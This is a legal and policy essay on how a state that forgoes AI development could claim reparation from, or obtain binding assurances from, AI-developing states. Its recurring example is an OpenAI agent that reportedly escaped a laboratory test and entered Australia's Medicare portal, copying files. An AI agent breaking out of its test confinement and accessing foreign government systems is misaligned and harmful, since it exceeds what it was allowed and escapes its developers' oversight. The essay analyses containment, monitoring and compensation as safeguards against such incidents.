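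The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may allow Australia to sue in American courts. It lets victims of computer break-ins sue, covers some computers outside the United States and defines "person" to include government bodies. A victim needs only $5,000 of loss in a year, and the cost of responding to the break-in and assessing the damage counts towards it. Investigators' time, which makes up much of Australia's loss, could therefore be the basis of its claim. The obstacle is that the act requires *intentional* access without authorisation. OpenAI would reply that nobody there meant the model to enter the portal, and courts have yet to settle whether a developer's choices in training and testing an agent can satisfy that requirement.

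A suit in California would also let Australia demand OpenAI's logs and question its engineers under oath. But OpenAI's lawyers could demand records of weaknesses in Australia's systems, which the government might prefer to keep secret. Australia would have to sue within two years of the intrusion or of discovering the damage.

An American judge might also decide that the case belongs in Australia. After the Bhopal gas leak, India sued Union Carbide, the American parent company, in New York on behalf of the victims. In 1986 the judge sent the case back to India, where the evidence and the victims were. India had claimed about $3 billion, and Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million. Australia could argue that its case should stay in the United States because most of the evidence about an escaped agent is in San Francisco.

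### Suing the foreign state

A suit against the American government in an Australian court would almost certainly fail, because states are generally immune from suit in each other's courts. Australia's statute makes an exception for death, injury and damage to tangible property, but only if the act or omission took place in Australia. An American failure to supervise OpenAI would have taken place in the United States, and copying files does no tangible damage. Suing in an American court would be little better, because the federal government accepts liability for many of its officials' mistakes, but not for claims that arise in a foreign country or for policy choices.

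In *Missouri v. China*, Missouri sued the Chinese government and several Chinese institutions over COVID-19 in April 2020. It overcame immunity on one claim but still recovered nothing. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that immunity barred the claims that China had hidden the outbreak and let the virus escape from a laboratory. The court allowed only the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because buying and selling goods is a commercial activity. An AI accident might fit this exception for commercial activity if a government's own laboratory sold access to the model, but not if the complaint was about poor regulation.

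China did not defend itself against Missouri's suit, and in March 2025 a judge entered a default judgment of about $24.5 billion, after tripling the state's estimated loss under antitrust law. China refused to recognise the judgment, and Missouri had collected nothing by the end of that year. Even after such a judgment, most property that a foreign state uses for public purposes, such as an embassy, is immune from seizure. In December 2025, Missouri officials announced that Chinese institutions had sued the state in Wuhan for about $50 billion. A government that sues another in its own courts should expect a similar suit in return.

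### Countermeasures and their price

If no court will hear its claim, an injured state may take countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes to the state that harmed it. For example, Australia might suspend a trade commitment to the United States until the American government regulated AI tests.

Under the ILC's articles on state responsibility, Australia would have to ask the United States to comply before taking countermeasures. It would also have to give notice of its decision to take them and offer to negotiate, unless it needed to act urgently. The aim must be compliance rather than punishment, and the countermeasures should as far as possible be reversible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. They must also end if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a tribunal that can make binding orders.

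A countermeasure must also be proportionate. In a 1997 case about the Danube, the ICJ held that Hungary had broken a treaty by abandoning its part of a joint dam project. Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the river along their border. The court found this disproportionate. Since the Medicare intrusion did little damage, only a small countermeasure could be lawful.

A state that takes a countermeasure also acts at its own risk. If a tribunal later decides that the other state did nothing wrong, the countermeasure was unlawful. The case against the United States over the June test is too uncertain to justify that risk.

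If an AI agent were still attacking hospitals from rented servers abroad, the victim state might want to break into the servers and stop it. It could justify this as a countermeasure only if the state where the servers are located had breached an international obligation owed to it. Otherwise, it could plead *necessity*, which does not require a breach but applies only if there is no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The plea also fails if the action would seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, so shutting down one server would be easier to justify than disabling a whole data centre.

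A state may also take unfriendly but lawful steps without proving any breach. Australia could stop buying OpenAI's services or, where its planning laws allow, refuse the data centres. But Australia would lose investment and might face retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory to American companies. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the intrusion added to existing friction over Australia's refusal to exempt AI training from copyright. Piper Alderman noted that the Australian parliamentary committee heard that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions, even those from close allies, can affect a country's access to advanced models.

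Several states could share the burden of countermeasures by acting together, but the law on this is unsettled. Estonia argued in 2019 that states may take countermeasures in support of the victim of a cyber operation, but France said the same year that they may not.

### What a successful claim is worth

Suppose that Australia did obtain a ruling that the United States had failed to supervise OpenAI. The ILC's articles provide five remedies.

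| Remedy | What it requires of the responsible state | What Australia might seek |
|---|---|---|
| Cessation | To end a breach that is still going on | Proper supervision of laboratory tests |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | To promise or take steps against another breach, if circumstances require | A rule that laboratories monitor their agents live |
| Restitution | To restore the earlier situation, if possible and not out of all proportion | Deletion of the copied files |
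| Compensation | To pay for financial loss that restitution does not repair | The cost of extra staff and of moving the portal's data |
| Satisfaction | To acknowledge the breach, express regret or apologise | An apology from the American government |

Restitution would achieve little here because the information the agent took has since become public, according to Boston 25 News. Satisfaction would add to what Australia already has, since only OpenAI has apologised so far. Cessation and guarantees would be worth most to a forgoing state, but courts are cautious about ordering a government to adopt particular rules. Germany sought such guarantees from the United States after Arizona executed two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom officials had not told of their right to consular help. In 2001 the ICJ held that an American programme to train and inform officials met Germany's request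 for a general assurance. The United States might likewise offer a programme of laboratory inspections, and a court might accept it without examining closely whether it worked.

Compensation could be very small. In 2018 the ICJ made its first award for environmental damage, after Nicaragua had dug channels through a Costa Rican wetland and felled nearly 300 trees. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million. The court awarded $378,890.59, which Nicaragua paid within weeks. The award included $120,000 for the damage to the environment itself, less than $3,000 for restoration and about $236,000 for expenses such as monitoring flights, and the rest was interest.

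The court also held that a state generally cannot recover the regular salaries of officials who deal with an incident, only unusual costs such as overtime or temporary staff. Under that rule Australia would lose much of its claim, though it might still recover the cost of outside experts. An award the size of Costa Rica's would do little to make a laboratory more careful. Information Age reported that OpenAI said in October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its records for other incidents.

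The UN Compensation Commission awarded far larger sums after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells and released oil into the sea. Governments claimed about $85 billion for environmental damage and related costs, and the commission awarded about $5.3 billion. It could pay because the Security Council made Iraq hand over a share of its oil revenue, at first up to 30 per cent. The United States or China could veto any similar scheme for an accident at one of its laboratories.

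A state without such control over the debtor's money may wait decades to be paid. In December 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for the deaths and damage caused by the 1946 explosions in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused. Britain tried to collect from Albanian gold that German troops had looted during the war and the Allies had recovered, but the court held in 1954 that it could not decide the claim to the gold without Albania's consent. The two governments settled only in 1992, after communist rule in Albania had ended. In 1996 Albania paid $2 million and got back about 1.5 tonnes of its gold. Even before adjusting for inflation, the payment was less than the original award converted at the December 1949 exchange rate.

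## What a credible assurance would have to contain

States already owe one another a duty to prevent significant harm across borders, so a state developing AI might add nothing by promising to be careful. A weak promise could even do damage, because the government could then claim to have dealt with the problem.

This objection is right about a promise that only repeats the existing rule in general words. But a promise could also fill at least four gaps in that rule. First, it could establish that the duty covers AI. The United States does not accept a general duty of care in cyberspace, and the ILC's articles on prevention may not apply to software. If the United States accepted the duty for AI systems, including models still in training or testing, a victim would not have to go through a long argument on this point that it might lose. Second, the promise could provide for payment without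 proof of fault, whereas customary law lets a careful state pay nothing. Third, it could require somebody to set the money aside before an accident. Fourth, it could include consent to a tribunal by the state developing the AI.

Canada's experience with Cosmos 954 shows why the last two additions matter. The space convention required no proof of fault, but it created no fund and no tribunal that could bind the Soviet Union. Canada settled for just under half of what it had claimed.

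A carelessly worded assurance could also take rights away from the state that forgoes AI development. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they added that its article on loss and damage provided no basis for liability. The state developing AI might ask for a similar disclaimer covering all AI accidents. The other state should refuse and insist on a clause that preserves its rights under general international law.

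### Statement, declaration or treaty

The easiest form to obtain is a political statement, such as the call Norway and Finland issued in September 2026. Ministers can agree on one in weeks, without a vote in parliament, and it can be as detailed as they like. Other governments can criticise a state that ignores it, but they cannot claim reparation, because the state has broken no legal obligation.

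A treaty binds every state that ratifies it and can include inspections, a schedule of payments and a tribunal, but it is slow to put in place. In the United States, the traditional route requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Congress would also have to approve any public money, whatever form the promise took.

A state can also bind itself through a public declaration that no other government signs. In the leading example, France was bound even though it never appeared in court and never said that it was accepting a legal obligation.

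### How France bound itself

The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) recounts that France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972. Most of the tests were at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia complained of fallout on its territory, and France replied that the amounts were negligible. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France. Australia asked the court to declare further atmospheric tests unlawful and to order France to stop.

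France replied that the court plainly had no jurisdiction, and sent no lawyers. In June the judges made an interim order that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia. France carried out two more series of tests anyway, in mid-1973 and mid-1974. Between the two, it withdrew from the 1928 treaty that Australia had cited as its main ground for suing.

French officials then began saying that the tests were ending. On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. Two days later France told New Zealand in a note that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". On 25 July the president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, said at a press conference that he had made clear this round would be the last. In October the defence minister said there would be no atmospheric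 tests in 1975. When somebody pointed out that he had dropped the earlier qualification, he confirmed it.

Lionel Murphy, Australia's attorney-general, thought this was not enough. He told the Senate in September that France could still change its mind and that Australia had no legal protection from further atmospheric tests.

On 20 December 1974 the International Court of Justice decided, by nine votes to six, that it no longer needed to rule on Australia's claim, because France had already bound itself to stop atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The court held that a public statement binds a state if the state intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the statement, replies to it or gives anything in return. It read the French statements as a whole and gave most weight to the president's. It based the obligation on good faith, so other governments could rely on what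 France had said publicly, and France could not arbitrarily reconsider.

Australia thus obtained a binding promise, although its own attorney-general had not recognised it as binding. It did not obtain a ruling on whether the tests were lawful. Four of the dissenters objected that a declaration of illegality had been Australia's basic claim and not just a means of stopping the tests, in an opinion published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 1974). Australia had not asked for damages and received none.

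The wording of the promise mattered again after June 1995, when President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of eight underground tests in the South Pacific. New Zealand went back to the court, relying on a passage of the 1974 judgment that allowed it to return if the judgment's "basis" changed. It argued that France first had to assess whether the tests would release radioactive material into the sea. According to the United Nations' summary, *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995), the judges dismissed the request by twelve votes to three because France had promised only to stop testing in the atmosphere and had kept that promise. Judge Weeramantry dissented, arguing that New Zealand was complaining of the same thing as in 1973, damage from French nuclear explosions in the Pacific.

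A promise about AI could leave a forgoing state unprotected in the same way. Suppose the United States declares that no laboratory will test an unreleased agent on the open internet without live monitoring. If an agent then escapes while a laboratory is using it to write its own software, the government can say this was not a test. A forgoing state should therefore ask for a promise that names the harm, such as unauthorised entry into foreign systems, as well as the activity.

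The French case is weaker evidence that such declarations restrain governments. France gave up atmospheric tests when it could replace them with underground ones, so it sacrificed little by keeping its promise. A government that had to hold back a laboratory while a rival caught up would be under much more pressure to break its word.

### The conditions for a binding declaration

The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) turned the 1974 reasoning into general conditions. A declaration, spoken or written, binds a state if it is public, shows an intention to be bound and uses clear and specific terms. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can always make one, and other ministers may do so within their own fields. If the terms are unclear, a court should read them narrowly.

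An American president could therefore give an accident assurance at a press conference. Nothing that OpenAI has promised Australia binds the United States, because Sam Altman cannot make commitments on the country's behalf. The president would also have to be precise. A statement that America takes AI safety seriously would create no obligation, but a commitment to report within 48 hours any unauthorised entry by an American laboratory's agent into another government's systems would probably create one, if he made clear that he meant it to be legally binding.

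Even then, a forgoing state should prefer a signed text. Before the ICJ ruled on a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali in 1986, Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept a mediation commission's findings. The judges did not treat this statement as binding, partly because the two governments could have made an ordinary agreement. A forgoing state in direct talks with Washington could also make one, so a court might decide that an American assurance given only in a speech was not binding.

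States without nuclear weapons doubted that the promises in the nuclear powers' 1995 statements were legally binding, and the International Law Commission remarked that the content of the statements supported their doubts. A state developing AI could make similar statements to get credit for an assurance without taking on an obligation.

A state may withdraw a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily. Under the ILC's tests, whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on what the declaration says about withdrawal, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A forgoing state can therefore ask for a notice period of, say, two years. If it closes a laboratory because of the assurance, it should say so publicly at the time, as evidence of reliance. The developing state might claim that a rival's sudden lead was a fundamental change, but that exception is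 narrow in law, and the declaration could rule out the argument in advance.

A declaration cannot oblige another state to do anything unless that state clearly accepts, so a promise by the United States would not commit any other state to forgo AI. For a bargain, the two sides would need matching declarations or a treaty. A declaration also gives no court jurisdiction by default, so the developing state would have to include its consent to a tribunal in the text.

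### Four packages

An assurance could range from an acknowledgement of existing law to a system of inspection and compensation. The table compares four versions, any of which a state could put in a declaration or treaty.

| Package | What the forgoing state gains | What the developing state gives up | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement: the duty of care covers AI | It no longer has to prove that the duty applies | The freedom to deny the duty | After an accident, in a dispute over how much care was due |
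| Warning and help | Time to protect its systems, and engineers who know the model | Control over when bad news comes out | A missed deadline, if the victim learns of the accident some other way |
| Insured payment | Money up to a limit, without proof of fault | Premiums for its laboratories, and the right to refuse a tribunal | A valid claim still unpaid after a fixed period |
| Inspected standards with a compensation fund | Fewer accidents, and payment for the rest | Some secrecy and speed, as well as the cost of the fund | A refused inspection or an uncorrected fault, possibly before any accident |

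The Medicare intrusion shows how much the packages differ. A restatement would have helped Australia very little, because Australia could show almost no damage. Under a duty to warn, its government would have heard about the intrusion in August. An insurance scheme would have paid for the investigators' time, but only if the text counted such costs as damage. Inspectors might have asked before June how OpenAI was confining the agent and who was watching it.

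Only the last package can reveal a failure before it harms anyone. It is also the hardest to negotiate, since inspectors would see valuable secrets. To judge a test, an inspector needs the plan, the barriers between the agent and the internet, the alarm settings and the logs, but not the model's weights. A right of entry for foreign inspectors, like the one in the Trail award, would make an AI standard much more credible than a report from the laboratory's own government would.

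*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a design that could support this package. The design combines national regulation with an international AI agency, an agreement to track advanced chips and an American-led project among allies. Together, these measures are meant to assure each government that other countries are developing frontier AI in ways that limit the threat to its security. The paper recommends incremental steps, on the grounds that states will not adopt all of this at once.

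### What prevention is worth beside payment

A forgoing state with limited bargaining power has to decide whether to press for safer laboratories or for more money. A simple calculation helps, though its figures are all illustrative rather than estimates of the real risk.

Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI accident that costs other countries $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so inspections that halve the chance are worth $5 billion a year to those countries. With the remaining chance at 0.5 per cent, a $10 billion compensation fund that pays out in full if the accident happens is worth $50 million a year, a hundredth as much as the inspections.

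The general formula shows what this result depends on. Let *p* be the yearly chance of the accident without inspections, *L* the loss, *F* the fund and *r* the share of the risk that inspections remove. Prevention is worth *r* × *p* × *L*, and the fund is worth (1 − *r*) × *p* × *F*. Dividing the first by the second gives

*r* / (1 − *r*) × *L* / *F*.

How prevention compares with payment does not depend on the chance of the accident, so experts who disagree wildly about that chance should still agree on the comparison. They would disagree about whether inspections are worth their cost. If the yearly chance is one in ten thousand, halving it is worth only $50 million, which might not pay for the inspectors, and the fund is worth $500,000.

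The choice between inspections and a larger fund depends on how well inspections work and how much of the loss the fund could cover. If inspections removed only 1 per cent of the risk, they would be worth $100 million a year in the first example, and the fund would be worth $99 million. A forgoing state should therefore prefer a larger fund only if it thinks inspections are almost useless, or if the fund could cover a large part of the loss.

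Small intrusions are different because a fund can pay for them in full. If there are 100 a year and each costs $1 million, halving their number saves $50 million, and compensation for the remaining 50 also comes to $50 million. For these accidents, a promise to pay is as valuable as prevention that stops half of them, and much easier to check.

The calculation puts no value on deaths. It also treats a dollar saved and a dollar received as equal, though prevention avoids a loss and compensation only moves it to somebody else. And it treats prevention and compensation as separate, though a compensation fund can encourage care if a laboratory that fails an inspection has to contribute more. Correcting for all this is unlikely to reverse a ratio of a hundred to one.

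The same figures suggest that a developing state will offer money before it offers inspections. A promise to pay up to $10 billion after a catastrophe has an expected cost of only $50 million to $100 million a year in this example, even if an insurer would charge more, whereas inspections could delay a valuable model. The forgoing state should not give up inspections in exchange for the money.

### What proposed AI bargains offer

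Most published proposals for compensating countries that do not lead in AI involve sharing its benefits. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three ways to do this: giving other countries resources such as computing power, giving them access to models, or giving them part of the profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats such sharing as an incentive for these countries to join a safety treaty. It also discusses a proposed international organisation that would certify whether states meet common standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

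Certification comes close to the first part of an accident assurance, because it would give a forgoing state some evidence about a developing state's rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further on enforcement. It considers devices that could verify limits on AI development, including an option for a form of mutual veto over developing or deploying AI. But its "balance of power" guarantees are meant to stop one state from getting too far ahead of others, which is a different danger from an accident.

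No published bargain seems to include all four parts of an accident assurance in return for a forgoing state's restraint. Shared benefits compensate the state for what it gives up, but not for the danger that remains. They may even increase its exposure if cheap access leads its hospitals and tax offices to depend on foreign models. A forgoing state could reasonably ask for an accident assurance as well as shared benefits.

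*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement that would remove much of the need for an assurance. Every party would stop work that materially advances towards superintelligence, and only parties could carry out certain less dangerous activities, under international supervision. A state that thought no assurance could make a catastrophe unlikely enough would have good reason to prefer such an agreement. That state would still want an assurance about ordinary AI agents, since the agent that entered the Medicare portal was far from superintelligent.

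### Objections to the bargain

A government that pays for accidents may think it has bought the right to cause them. The American payment to Japan after the Bikini test gives this worry some support, because it left the United States free to go on testing. In law, payment does not end a state's duty to stop a breach, and the assurance could say so expressly. Having to pay can also make a laboratory more careful, though a low cap weakens that incentive. The worry is therefore serious for a capped fund without safety standards, and much less so for a fund accompanied by inspections.

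Compensation is also useless after a large enough catastrophe, because the developing state might be unable to pay. An assurance could reduce this problem a little by keeping the fund's money outside the developing states, so that it would survive an accident there. It could also promise help in kind, since a country whose power grid had failed would need generators and engineers before money. Tran cites the European Union's civil protection mechanism, through which members share resources in emergencies.

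If the United States and China both gave assurances, each might blame the other for an agent that nobody could trace. The simplest remedy is a joint fund that pays the victim before the two governments settle who was responsible. This would not work if only one state joined, because it would not want to pay for its rival's accidents. The assurance could then presume that an untraced agent came from the member state's territory unless complete logs from that state's laboratories showed otherwise, which would also give the laboratories a reason to keep good logs. But a developer's logs do not record what a model with published weights does when others run it, so a single state would probably insist on excluding such models.

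Rivalry is a more serious problem for prevention, because each government may refuse to delay its own laboratories while the other's continue. A promise that takes effect only when both governments have made it would address this, but it would give a forgoing state nothing until then. The Center on International Cooperation describes the current agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents as narrow. A forgoing state could ask each of them to make the less demanding promises immediately, and let only the more demanding ones depend on the other government making them too.

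The bargain might also leave some countries worse off. If states developing frontier AI owed their best promises only to countries that had agreed to forgo it, a country outside the agreement could suffer the same accident and receive nothing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the important risks fall on all of humanity and therefore expects members to press other states to join. This supports broad membership, but it would be hard to justify withholding a warning from a hospital because its government had not signed.

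It makes more sense to extend some promises to every country and limit others to members. Safer tests protect everyone, because nobody can contain an agent for the benefit of members alone. Warning non-members as well takes almost no extra effort. The states developing frontier models could reserve the fund and the tribunal for members, as a reason to join. Most countries would give up little by joining, because they have no prospect of building a frontier model. The text should add that non-members keep all their rights under customary law. Otherwise, a state developing these models might argue that it owed non-members nothing.

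The right to compensation should outlast the agreement by several years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals for limiting AI development expect the limits to end eventually, and an agent that escaped before then could do its damage afterwards. The forgoing state should also be free to resume development if the developing state seriously breaches its assurance. That threat is weak if the forgoing state has fallen years behind, so the money already in the fund would protect it better.

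A state that develops AI would need a reason to agree to any of this. One small country's restraint is worth little to Washington or Beijing, but a group of countries could offer more, including a common market for certified models and sites for data centres. There is enough interest to form such a group. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. Tran thinks an extreme emergency might briefly persuade rival governments to accept binding limits. Governments agreed on the two nuclear conventions within five months of Chernobyl, and a group that had a text ready before a serious AI accident would be much better placed to use such a moment.
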